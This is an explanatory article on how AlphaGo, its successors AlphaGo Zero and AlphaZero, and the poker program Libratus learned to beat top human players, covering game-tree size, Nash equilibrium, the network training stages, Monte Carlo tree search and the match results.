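# AlphaGo and Libratus: how programs came to outplay the best humans at Go and poker, and what that shows beyond games

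## What makes Go and poker hard for a computer?

AlphaGo and Libratus are computer programs that beat leading human specialists at Go and at two-player poker. DeepMind, an AI company in London owned by Google, built AlphaGo, which won its match against the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus, which beat four professional poker players in January 2017. The methods that worked for chess had not worked as well for either game. Go has a vast number of possible continuations and no quick way to tell who is ahead. Poker has a vast number of possible bets, and its hidden cards change what it means to play well.

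### The rules

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black starts. Stones never move, but they can be captured. A player who fills the last empty intersection next to an enemy stone, or next to a connected group of enemy stones, removes that stone or group from the board. No move may recreate an earlier position, which stops captures from repeating forever. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the higher score wins. White normally gets a few extra points for moving second. Japanese rules count a little differently but nearly always produce the same winner.

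Texas hold'em is a form of poker in which the players share some of the cards. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes the standard two-player version that researchers use. Each player begins every hand (one deal of the cards) with a stack of $20,000, so winning one hand gives no extra betting power in the next. One player must put $50 (the small blind) into the pot and the other $100 (the big blind), and the players swap blinds after each hand. Each player receives two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three shared cards then go face up on the table, followed by a second round of betting; a fourth shared card and a fifth each bring another round. On their turn, a player can fold (give up the hand and the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. "No-limit" means that a raise can be any whole number of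 dollars up to the player's remaining stack, as long as it is at least $100 and no smaller than the previous raise in that round. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand from their two cards and the five shared ones wins the pot.

### Why a computer cannot try everything

A game tree is a map of everything that can happen in a game. The starting position is its root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each path from the root to a finished game is one complete line of play. For a game like Go there is, in principle, a mechanical way to play perfectly. Finished games have known results. One move before the end, the player to move picks the branch with the best result, and that choice fixes what the position is worth. The same step applies one move earlier, and so on back to the root. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep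 Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, write the rule as

v\*(s) = max over a of −v\*(f(s, a)),

where s is a position, a is a legal move and f(s, a) is the position after that move. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the player about to move is equally bad for the player who has just moved.

Go has far too many possible lines of play for a computer to check them all. If a player has b legal moves at each turn and a game lasts d turns, there are about b^d lines of play. Silver and colleagues estimate that b is about 35 and d about 80 for chess, which makes roughly 10^123 lines. For Go, b is about 250 and d about 150, which makes roughly 10^360. A machine that checked 200 million lines every second would need around 10^344 years. Many lines pass through the same positions, so there are far fewer distinct positions than lines. *Learning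 to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives the number as about 10^170, which is still far too many to check.

Size only partly explains why Go took computers so long to master. Chess has 10^123 lines of play, also too many to search, yet a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Chess programs look some moves ahead, then score the position they have reached with an evaluation function, a formula used in place of searching the rest of the game. Even a crude formula is useful in chess, because the side with more pieces is usually winning. Go has no such guide, because all stones are alike, strong players capture few of them, and a stone's value may only become clear at the end of the game. Plaat notes that programmers never found a rule of thumb that could estimate territory well and fast enough. Programs can also reduce the search by considering only promising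 moves, but in Go a rule for recognising those moves was about as hard to write. AlphaGo's designers had to find other ways to evaluate positions and to select moves worth searching.

### Hidden cards

Go is a game of perfect information, meaning both players see the whole state of the game. Poker is a game of imperfect information, because some of the state is hidden. A poker player faces a collection of positions that look identical, one for each pair of cards the opponent might hold, and must act the same way in all of them. Game theorists call such a collection an information set. Information sets are the natural unit for measuring the size of a poker game, since a strategy needs one rule for each.

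*Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives an exact count of the decision points in the $50/$100 game with $20,000 stacks, about 6.4 × 10^161. Someone who could see all the cards would distinguish about 6.3 × 10^164 states of the game, or about 990 times as many. The factor is about 990 because nearly all the decision points lie in the last betting round, when a player has seen seven of the 52 cards and the opponent could hold any of 990 two-card hands. Solving the game with the standard algorithm would take about 10^138 yottabytes of memory (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes).

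Most of that size comes from the number of possible bets. Johanson also measured an earlier competition game with blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $400. The stacks are worth 200 big blinds in both games, so a human player would treat them as nearly the same, yet the earlier one has only about 10^48 decision points because its players bet in much coarser steps. A program gains very little from telling a bet of $101 apart from one of $99, so researchers can solve a smaller game with fewer bet sizes and hope that the answer carries over. Even 10^48 decision points are too many for any computer to handle. Limit hold'em, the simpler variant with fixed bet sizes, has about 10^14, or 10^13 after merging hands that differ only in the names of the suits, and researchers had essentially solved it by 2015.

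The simple form of the backward calculation fails in poker, however much computing power is available, because it assumes the player knows which position the game is in. Brown and Sandholm (2017) point out in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that the best move in a perfect-information game depends only on the current position and on what can follow from it. Almost every strong program for chess or Go relies on this. In poker, however, the best play in one situation can depend on what the player would have done in situations that never came up.

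### Policies, values and learning from play

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. It might put 60% on one Go move and 40% on another, or it might always choose the same one. Poker researchers usually call a policy that covers every decision point in the game a *strategy*. The *value* of a situation is the expected final result from there, given the policies that both players follow. Silver and colleagues score a win at Go as +1 and a loss as −1, so a position that a player wins 60% of the time has a value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In poker the result is the money won or lost.

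Both games are *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Poker is simplest to analyse with two players. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that when there are more, players can collude, or one bad player can make a mediocre one look strong, so it is hard to tell who played best.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a reward (a number that scores the outcome) and adjusts its policy to get more reward. In supervised learning, by contrast, the program imitates examples that already include the right answer. Rewards can be sparse. AlphaGo's reward is zero until the game ends, when it is +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so a game of 150 turns produces one score that doesn't show which moves led to the result. A program therefore needs a great many games. *Self-play* is an easy way to get them, because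 the program plays against itself or its earlier versions and no human has to take part. The opponent also gets stronger as the program does.

### Why a good player may have to be random

In Go, a player who knew the value of every position could always pick the best move and would lose nothing by being predictable. When information is hidden, an opponent can exploit a predictable player. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The players choose at the same moment, so neither can see the other's choice. Suppose the winner gets 1 point from the loser and a tie is worth nothing. Someone who always plays rock loses a point every game to an opponent who has noticed and plays paper. Always playing paper or scissors fails in the same way.

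Suppose instead that a player chooses rock half of the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each. The opponent's best reply is still paper, which beats rock in half of the games, ties in a quarter and loses in a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points per game. The advantage disappears only when the player chooses each option a third of the time. Every reply then earns zero on average, even if the opponent knows the probabilities.

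If both players choose in this way they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. *Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this standard. Brown and Sandholm define it by way of the best response, BR(σ), which is the opponent's most profitable reply to a strategy σ:

e(σ) = u(σ\*, BR(σ\*)) − u(σ, BR(σ)).

Here u is the average payoff to the player whose strategy comes first, and σ\* is an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors the first term is zero. Always playing rock makes the second term −1, so its exploitability is 1 point per game. Exploitability is 0.25 for the half-rock mixture and 0 for the even mixture.

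If a poker player makes large bets only with strong cards, the opponent soon folds to every large bet, but if the player bluffs constantly, the opponent calls. The value of a bluff therefore depends on how often the player bluffs, as Brown and Sandholm stress in their account of Libratus. A poker program has to find the right frequencies as well as the right actions.

In a two-player zero-sum game where the players alternate positions, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against anyone, but it does not adapt to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every game. An equilibrium strategy can still profit from weak opponents in poker, because the game offers many chances for outright mistakes, such as calling a big final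 bet with a hand too weak to beat even a bluff, that lose money even against an equilibrium strategy.

### What "superhuman" means, and where things stood in 2015

A program is superhuman at a game if it plays better than the best people under a stated version of the rules, time limit and hardware. In poker, it must do so over enough hands to outweigh the luck of the cards. A superhuman program need not play perfectly. The checkers program Chinook won the man-machine world title in 1994 and defended it a year later with one win and 31 draws, but its developer Jonathan Schaeffer and his team did not prove until 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

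Superhuman play also doesn't guarantee safety against every opponent. A match measures results only against the players who took part, while exploitability is how much a strategy would lose to the opponent who best counters it. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock will beat opponents who favor scissors but lose every game to one who always plays paper. When Johanson wrote in 2013, researchers could compute the best counter to a limit hold'em strategy, but the no-limit game was too big.

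Programs had been overtaking people one game at a time since the early 1990s. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached world-class strength at backgammon in 1992 with a small neural network that learned mostly through self-play. Chinook followed in checkers. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½, searching up to 200 million positions a second. Go programs were still weak at the time. After 2006, a new method called Monte Carlo tree search, which judged positions by playing out many sampled continuations, raised them to strong amateur level, but Plaat recalls that progress then stalled. Silver and colleagues write that people had thought a program was at least a decade away from beating a professional on the full board without a handicap. The annual computer poker competition had included no-limit hold'em since 2007, but no program had beaten top professionals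 at it.

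## How did AlphaGo learn, and how did it choose a move?

AlphaGo combined neural networks with a tree search. A neural network is a large formula that turns an input, such as a Go position, into an output, such as a probability for each move. Training changes the formula's millions of numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the outputs become useful. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo's networks in three stages before it played any matches. During a game, a policy network focused the search on a few promising moves, and a value network evaluated positions without playing on to the end. The team's January 2016 paper describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui. DeepMind strengthened the program further before it played Lee Sedol.

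### Stage one: imitating human players

The policy network first learned to predict human moves. Silver and colleagues took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, played by strong players ranked 6 to 9 dan. They kept back a million positions for testing and trained the network on the rest. Each example paired a position with the move the human chose.

The network receives the board as a stack of 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers. Some grids mark each side's stones. Others hold facts that follow from the rules, such as how many empty points are next to each group, or how many turns ago a stone was played. Two grids show whether a move would capture stones in a "ladder", a common chasing sequence, or escape from one. The network is convolutional, meaning each layer slides the same small filters across the whole board, so a pattern learned in one corner can be recognized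 in the others. There are 13 layers, and the later ones combine small patterns into larger ones. The last layer gives a probability for every legal move.

The training rule is

Δσ ∝ ∂ log p_σ(a|s) / ∂σ.

Here σ stands for the weights, s for the position, a for the human's move, and p_σ(a|s) for the probability the network gives that move. The right-hand side is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, and Δσ is a small step in that direction. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

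The best network predicted the human move in 57.0% of the test positions. This was a good result, because strong players often disagree about where to play. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already trained a similar 12-layer network on the same number of KGS games. It predicted 55% of the moves, while one of the researchers, a 6-dan player, predicted about 52%. The move actually played was among the network's top ten choices 94% of the time, so a search that looked only at those ten would seldom miss it. Small gains in accuracy made a big difference to playing strength. A 3-layer network with 48.0% accuracy won 62% of its games against the older program GNU Go, and the 12-layer network won 97%.

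Silver and colleagues compare their 57.0% accuracy with 44.4%, the best result from any other research group, reported in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014). About half of that lead seems to come from showing the network how recently each stone was played. AlphaGo's network reached 49.2% when its input showed just the stones, and 55.7% when the input also showed how recent each one was. Clark and Storkey withheld the previous moves because a network might otherwise learn to play near the last stone instead of judging the position.

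The most accurate network was too slow to use in a match. It averaged its answers over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which took about 55 milliseconds per position. The smaller network that AlphaGo used in matches was 55.4% accurate but took about 5 milliseconds. When Silver and colleagues put the slower network into AlphaGo's search, it won only 5% of games against the smaller one.

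They also needed a policy that could play out whole games very quickly, so they trained a much simpler formula on 8 million positions from another server, Tygem. It scores each candidate move by adding up learned values for the small patterns of stones around that move and the previous one. This *rollout policy* predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but it picks a move in 2 microseconds, compared with roughly 3 milliseconds for a policy network.

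### Stage two: self-play

A network that imitates people learns which moves they are likely to play, but those moves don't always win. In the second stage, Silver and colleagues copied the imitation network's weights into a new policy network and trained it to win games against earlier versions of itself. If it had always faced its latest version, it could have learned tricks that work only against that opponent, so the researchers picked each opponent at random from a pool and added the current version to the pool after every 500 batches of games.

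They used REINFORCE, a policy gradient method, meaning one that adjusts a policy's weights directly to increase the expected reward. Its update is

Δρ ∝ z_t · ∂ log p_ρ(a_t|s_t) / ∂ρ,

where ρ stands for the new network's weights, a_t is the move that the network played at turn t in position s_t, and z_t is the game's final reward, +1 or −1. Apart from z_t, this is the same formula as in stage one. After a win, the update makes each of the network's moves more likely in the position where it played them. After a loss, it makes them less likely.

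The size of the push depends on how likely the move was. The network's last layer computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. If a move had a probability of 20% and the network won, the update raises its raw score in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For a move that had a probability of 90%, the factor is only 0.1.

Every move in a won game gets the same credit, even blunders, but good moves appear more often in wins than in losses, so over many games the training makes them more likely. Silver and colleagues ran 1.28 million games in 10,000 batches of 128, which took a day on 50 GPUs. They also tried replacing the result, z_t, with z_t − v(s_t), where v(s_t) is a forecast of that result, so that moves get little credit for winning a game that was already nearly won. This helped a little, but they could use it only on a second run through the whole process, because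 the forecast came from the value network of stage three.

The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network, with neither using search. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ranked at 2 amateur dan and simulated 100,000 games before each move. Against Pachi, the network again used no search and picked each move at random, weighted by the probabilities it had computed.

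Silver and colleagues compare this 85% with an earlier result of 11% for supervised learning. The 11% came from a 2014 network by Maddison and colleagues, which played Pachi at 100,000 simulations. Later accounts can obscure this. Plaat, for instance, uses the 11% to show how much reinforcement learning mattered, without saying which network it came from. AlphaGo's own imitation network, playing without any search, won 55% of its games against Pachi in the 2016 paper's tournament, even though Pachi's limit there was 400,000 simulations. A rise from 55% to 85% is therefore a fairer estimate of what self-play added, and even that may be too high, because the self-play network faced Pachi at only 100,000 simulations.

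### Stage three: judging positions

The third stage produced the value network. Ideally it would compute v\*(s), the result under perfect play, but nobody knows that for a typical Go position. Silver and colleagues instead estimated the average result when the self-play network, their strongest policy, plays both sides from s. The value network looks much like the policy network, except that it gives a single number between −1 and +1. Its update is

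Δθ ∝ (z − v_θ(s)) · ∂v_θ(s) / ∂θ,

where θ stands for its weights and z for the actual result. If the forecast was 0.2 and the player won, the error is 0.8 and the update raises the forecast. If the player lost, the error is −1.2 and the update lowers it by more.

Training on positions from human games gave poor results. The 29.4 million positions came from only 160,000 games, so about 180 positions shared each result, and consecutive positions differed by a single stone. A large network can lower its training error by memorising which game a position belongs to and who won it, but this does not help it predict the result of a new game. This problem is called overfitting. The average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on the test positions.

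Silver and colleagues got round the problem by generating more than 30 million new games and taking one position from each. They built each game in three parts:

1. They picked a turn number U at random between 1 and 450, and the imitation network played both sides up to the move before it.
2. At turn U the program played a random legal move.
3. The self-play network played both sides from there to the end.

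The training set included only the position just after the random move and the game's final result. The imitation network and the random move made the positions more varied. The self-play network played every move after the recorded position, so the result still reflected that network's strength. After a week of training on 50 GPUs, the error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions, so little overfitting remained.

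The researchers then compared the value network with an older way of judging a position: playing the game out many times and averaging the results. The value network was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 playouts with the fast rollout policy. It was nearly as accurate as playouts with the self-play network and used 15,000 times less computation.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Playouts were the start of Monte Carlo tree search. Plaat traces the idea in Go to a 1993 program by the physicist Brügmann, which played random moves to the end of the game over and over and chose the first move with the best average result. It was weak, because it spread its effort evenly and assumed random replies. In 2006 Rémi Coulom added a tree that grows during the search and steers new playouts towards moves that have done well so far. A typical program of this kind gives each move the score

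w/n + C·√(ln N / n),

where w is the number of playouts won after that move, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position before it, and C is a constant. The first term favours moves with good results. The second favours moves that the search has rarely tried, since their results may so far have been bad luck. The program tries the move with the highest score, updates the counts and repeats.

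AlphaGo kept this structure but used its networks to guide the search. For each move a in a position s, the search tree stores a prior probability P(s, a) from the policy network, the number of visits N(s, a), and the average result so far, Q(s, a). Each simulation has four steps.

**Selection.** The simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest value of

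Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where "total visits" counts the visits to all the moves in that position. The second term is a bonus for exploration. It is large when the policy network considers a move likely and the search has seldom tried it, and it shrinks as visits to the move accumulate. The constant c sets how much the search explores.

**Expansion.** Once the search has visited a move often enough (the starting threshold was 40 visits), the program adds the resulting position to the tree. The policy network evaluates that position once, and its probabilities become the priors for the moves there. Because the network is slow compared with the rest of the search, a simple pattern-based policy provides temporary priors until the network's probabilities are ready.

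**Evaluation.** When the simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program evaluates that position in two ways. The value network gives a forecast v, and the fast rollout policy plays one game to the end, with result z. The program combines them as

V = (1 − λ)·v + λ·z.

Silver and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives the value network's forecast and the rollout result equal weight. If the forecast is 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss, V is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. A single rollout is very noisy, but the search averages thousands of them.

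In the backup step, the program goes back up the path and adds one to each move's visit count. It also averages V into each move's Q, with the sign set for the player who made the move. A good result for Black therefore counts in favor of Black's moves on the path and against White's.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the most visited move. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average value, which may come from a few lucky simulations. The program keeps the part of the tree below the chosen move and continues searching while the opponent thinks. It resigns when even its best move has a Q below −0.8, or a 10% chance of winning.

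### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, the search has made 100 visits, and c is 1. The square root of the total visits is 10.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.52 | 0.6 × 10 / 61 = 0.10 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.3 | 35 | 0.55 | 0.3 × 10 / 36 = 0.08 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.1 × 10 / 6 = 0.17 | 0.67 |

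The next simulation tries C, although C has the lowest prior and the lowest average, because five visits are too few to rule it out. If this simulation also returns 0.50, C's score falls to 0.64, which is still the highest, so the search visits C again. If the second simulation also returns 0.50, C's score falls to 0.626, just below B's 0.634, and the search switches to B. If the first simulation instead returns a clear win (V = 1), C's average rises to 0.58 and its score to 0.73, and the search keeps exploring C.

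If the search stopped at 100 visits, A would be the most visited move, but B would have the best average. AlphaGo's match version searched for longer when the most visited move didn't have the best average. It also used a c of 5, which according to Plaat was high compared with earlier Go programs. With c at 5, the three scores would be 1.01, 0.97 and 1.33, so the search would favour C much more strongly.

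### Why the weaker policy guided the search better

AlphaGo played better when its priors came from the imitation network than when they came from the self-play network, even though the self-play network won more than four out of five games between the two. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

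The selection formula shows why that could matter. A network that plays without search must get its first choice right, whereas in a search a good move only needs a prior large enough for the program to try it, and the search can then correct the ranking. If a more confident policy gave C a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.1, C's score in the example would be 0.52, well below the others, and the search would pass it over even if it were the best move. The explanation is plausible, but the paper offers it as a presumption and reports no experiment that isolates the cause. Plaat still considers the result surprising and not fully understood.

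A value network trained on the self-play network's games worked better in AlphaGo than one trained on the imitation network's games. This is probably because the self-play network was the stronger player, and a forecast of how strong players would finish a game should be closer to the result of perfect play.

### What each part contributed

Silver and colleagues removed parts of the program one at a time and played the resulting versions against one another and against other Go programs, with five seconds per move. They rated every program on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of the time.

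| Version | Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
| No value network | yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| No rollouts | yes | yes | no | 2177 |
| No policy network | no | yes | yes | 2077 |
| Value network only | no | yes | no | 1655 |
| Policy network only, no search | yes | no | no | 1517 |
| Rollouts only | no | no | yes | 1457 |

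Removing the policy network lowered the program's rating by 813 points, the largest loss from removing any one part. This understates the value of having any learned policy at all, because the versions without the network still used the simple pattern-based policy for their priors. Search contributed more to playing strength than any single network. The imitation network was rated 1517 when it picked moves on its own and 2890 inside the full program.

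AlphaGo played better with both the value network and rollouts than with either alone. The full program won 95% of its games against the version without the value network and 99% against the version without rollouts. Silver and colleagues explain this by the different weaknesses of the two methods. The value network approximates the outcome of strong play but can misjudge a position, while a rollout scores a finished game exactly but reaches it through weak moves. When the two reduced versions played each other, the one with rollouts won 61% of the games.

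### Hardware and results against other programs

The single-machine version ran 40 simulations in parallel, called search threads, on 48 ordinary processors and 8 GPUs. To keep the threads from all exploring the same line, the program temporarily recorded three imaginary losses for every move that a thread was examining. A larger version spread the work over 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs and won 77% of its games against the single machine. The gains shrank as more hardware was added. At two seconds per move, going from one GPU to two added 557 Elo points, and going from four to eight added 40. Expanding the larger version from 176 to 280 GPUs added 28.

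The other programs in the tournament were Crazy Stone and Zen, the strongest commercial ones, and Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go, which are open source. AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against them. With a head start of four stones for its opponent, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. White kept its usual compensation points in these games, so the head start amounted to three free moves. The distributed version, which played other programs without handicaps, won every game.

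The programs did not use equal hardware in these games. Each ran on its own machine with the same specifications, but Crazy Stone used 32 processors, Zen used 8, and neither used GPUs. This difference is unlikely to explain a result of 494 to 1. With a single GPU, AlphaGo was still rated 2181, about 250 points above Crazy Stone, even at two seconds per move instead of five.

AlphaGo won by examining fewer positions more carefully. Silver and colleagues write that it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. According to Andy Okun's report on a talk David Silver gave in China in 2017, the version that played Lee Sedol searched 100,000 moves a second and followed lines up to 50 moves deep.

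### How much of this was self-play?

The 2016 version of AlphaGo relied less on self-play than its reputation suggests. The rollout policy and the policy network that guided the search were both trained only on human games. A second policy network, trained by self-play, did not choose moves in the final program. It generated the games used to train the value network, and the opening moves of those games came from the policy network trained on human games.

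The tournament shows roughly how much self-play helped. The version without the value network contained nothing that came from self-play, yet it rated 2416 and won 98% of its games against both Crazy Stone and Zen. Human examples, rollouts and search were enough to beat every earlier program by a wide margin. Adding the value network raised AlphaGo's rating on a single machine by another 474 points, almost to Fan Hui's 2908. Training the value network on games between copies of the imitation network might have produced some of that gain without the reinforcement learning of stage two. Silver and colleagues found that this worked less well, but they do not say by how much.

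Okun reported that by the time of Silver's 2017 talk, DeepMind had a version called AlphaGo Master, whose policy and value networks both learned from games its predecessors had played against themselves.

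## How did later versions learn Go without human games?

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, began by playing random moves and learned only from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a simpler design than the original AlphaGo's. One network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and the search no longer used rollouts. The input shrank from 48 grids to 17, which showed where each side's stones stood on the current turn and the seven before it, and whose turn it was. DeepMind did without human games because, as *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) explains, human expertise on some problems costs too much, is unreliable or does not exist.

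The version that beat Lee Sedol had already moved toward learning without human games. Its value network learned from fast games that the full AlphaGo program played against itself, whereas the earlier version's had learned from games between policy networks alone. DeepMind repeated this process of self-play and training several times, and AlphaGo Zero learned entirely this way.

### The training loop

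The network takes a position s and gives two outputs, a probability p for each move and a value v. Training repeats the following cycle:

1. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The network supplies the priors and the values of new positions.
2. The search's visit counts become a second set of move probabilities, π. If the search visited three moves 60, 35 and 5 times, π is 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. For the first 30 moves of a game the program picks at random with these probabilities, so that its games differ. After that it plays the most visited move.
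3. When the game ends, the program stores each position with its π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
5. The adjusted network guides the searches in the next batch of games.

Before each search, the program also mixes random noise into the network's prior probabilities for moves in the current position, giving the noise a weight of one quarter. The search therefore sometimes tries moves to which the network gave a low probability.

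Step 4 works by reducing a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the forecast, which the original value network also learned to reduce. The second term is the sum of −π × log p over all the moves, and it is smallest when p equals π. If the network gave the three moves above probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this term would be 0.843, compared with 0.824 if the network matched the search exactly. Training raises the second move's raw score and lowers the third's, each in proportion to the gap of 0.05, and leaves the first unchanged. The last term penalizes large weights to discourage overfitting, where θ stands for the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant (0.0001 here).

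### Why the loop improves play

The cycle is a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how good each situation is if play continues under the current policy. Policy improvement uses those estimates to build a better policy. In a small problem, a computer can do both steps exactly and find the best policy by repeating them. Go is too large for that, so AlphaGo Zero approximates both steps, using the results of its games to evaluate the policy and search to improve it.

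The loop works only if the search chooses better moves than the network guiding it would choose alone. In DeepMind's final tournament, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 Elo with five seconds of search per move. Its network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, was rated 3,055. Training had made the network alone nearly as strong as the version that beat Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144 with search.

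Anthony, Tian and Barber published much the same idea five months before DeepMind, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). They call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. They worked on 9 by 9 Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. A search guided by a trained apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without one, even though the network halved the search's speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search raised its win rate to only 56%.

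They also tested what the apprentice should copy. One network learned to predict only the expert's chosen move, and another learned to predict the share of search visits each move received. The two predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit counts show when two moves are nearly equal, so training can favor accuracy in positions where the choice matters. They also keep some probability on the second-best moves, which later searches may need to reconsider. This may be why AlphaGo Zero avoided a problem in the original AlphaGo, whose self-play network concentrated on one move and guided the search worse than the imitation network did.

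### Why self-play did not go in circles

A program that trains by playing itself may learn to beat its current self, forget how to handle an older style and end up cycling between strategies, as players of rock-paper-scissors might. AlphaGo Zero did not use the original AlphaGo's pool of past opponents, yet Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that it improved smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect.

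The search is the likely reason. REINFORCE, the older method, rewards every move in a won game, including a trick that worked only because the opponent replied badly. A search tries other replies, and once it finds a better one, it visits the trick less often. The network then learns to avoid the trick, even if the trick won the game. The search also gives the network a target for every possible move in every position, while the game result is one number for the whole game.

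DeepMind did not run an experiment on AlphaGo Zero that isolates this cause. Anthony and colleagues found supporting evidence in another game, Hex, where their method trained a better network than REINFORCE did. Another possible explanation is a safeguard in AlphaGo Zero's training, which let a new network take over the self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far. But DeepMind's next program dropped this test and still learned well, so the safeguard cannot have been essential.

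### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours it played that version under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours per player, and won 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48.

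A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm and type of network, but started from human games and kept the hand-made inputs and the rollouts. The match therefore cannot show how much the human games alone mattered.

Network design also contributed to the 100–0 result, alongside self-play. AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of computing a new output. When DeepMind trained several designs on the same set of games, the residual design added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600.

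To test the value of human data more fairly, DeepMind kept the design fixed, training an identical network on the KGS games and giving it the same search. This player was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours. The self-taught network chose the professionals' moves less often than the human-trained one (49.0% against 54.3%), but it predicted the winners of their games more accurately (an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207).

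After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its play showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones would survive. It also found many *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals have worked out over generations, and used some for a while before dropping them. At 47 hours, the corner sequence it played most often was one that professionals also use, but it later preferred a previously unknown variation.

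AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late, although human beginners learn them early. Unlike the original AlphaGo, it had no input grids that identified them. Ladders may have been hard to learn because they can run across the whole board, while each layer of a convolutional network combines only neighbouring points.

### AlphaZero: the same method for chess and shogi

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of the program. The team trained a separate network for each of three games, Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with nearly identical settings. Because chess can end in a draw, the network's value estimate became the expected result, with a draw counting as 0.

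AlphaZero also used less built-in knowledge about Go than AlphaGo Zero. A Go position keeps its value if someone rotates or reflects the board, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to turn each training position into eight. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero didn't use this method in any of its three games, including Go.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Training time |
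|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | – | 40 | 34 hours |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs in chess and shogi. The short training times reflect the use of 5,000 TPUs to generate self-play games. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after four hours of training, equivalent to more than two years on a single TPU. The matches also used unequal hardware, with AlphaZero running on four TPUs and its opponents each running on 64 ordinary processor threads.

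Chess was a harder test of the method's generality than another board game like Go would have been. For decades, the best chess programs had used alpha-beta search, which assumes the best reply at every turn and skips lines that cannot affect the choice. Programs that used Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero did, had been much weaker. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, which used alpha-beta search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search suits a neural network because it averages the network's evaluations over many positions, so errors tend to cancel out, while alpha-beta search can carry the largest error back to the choice of move.

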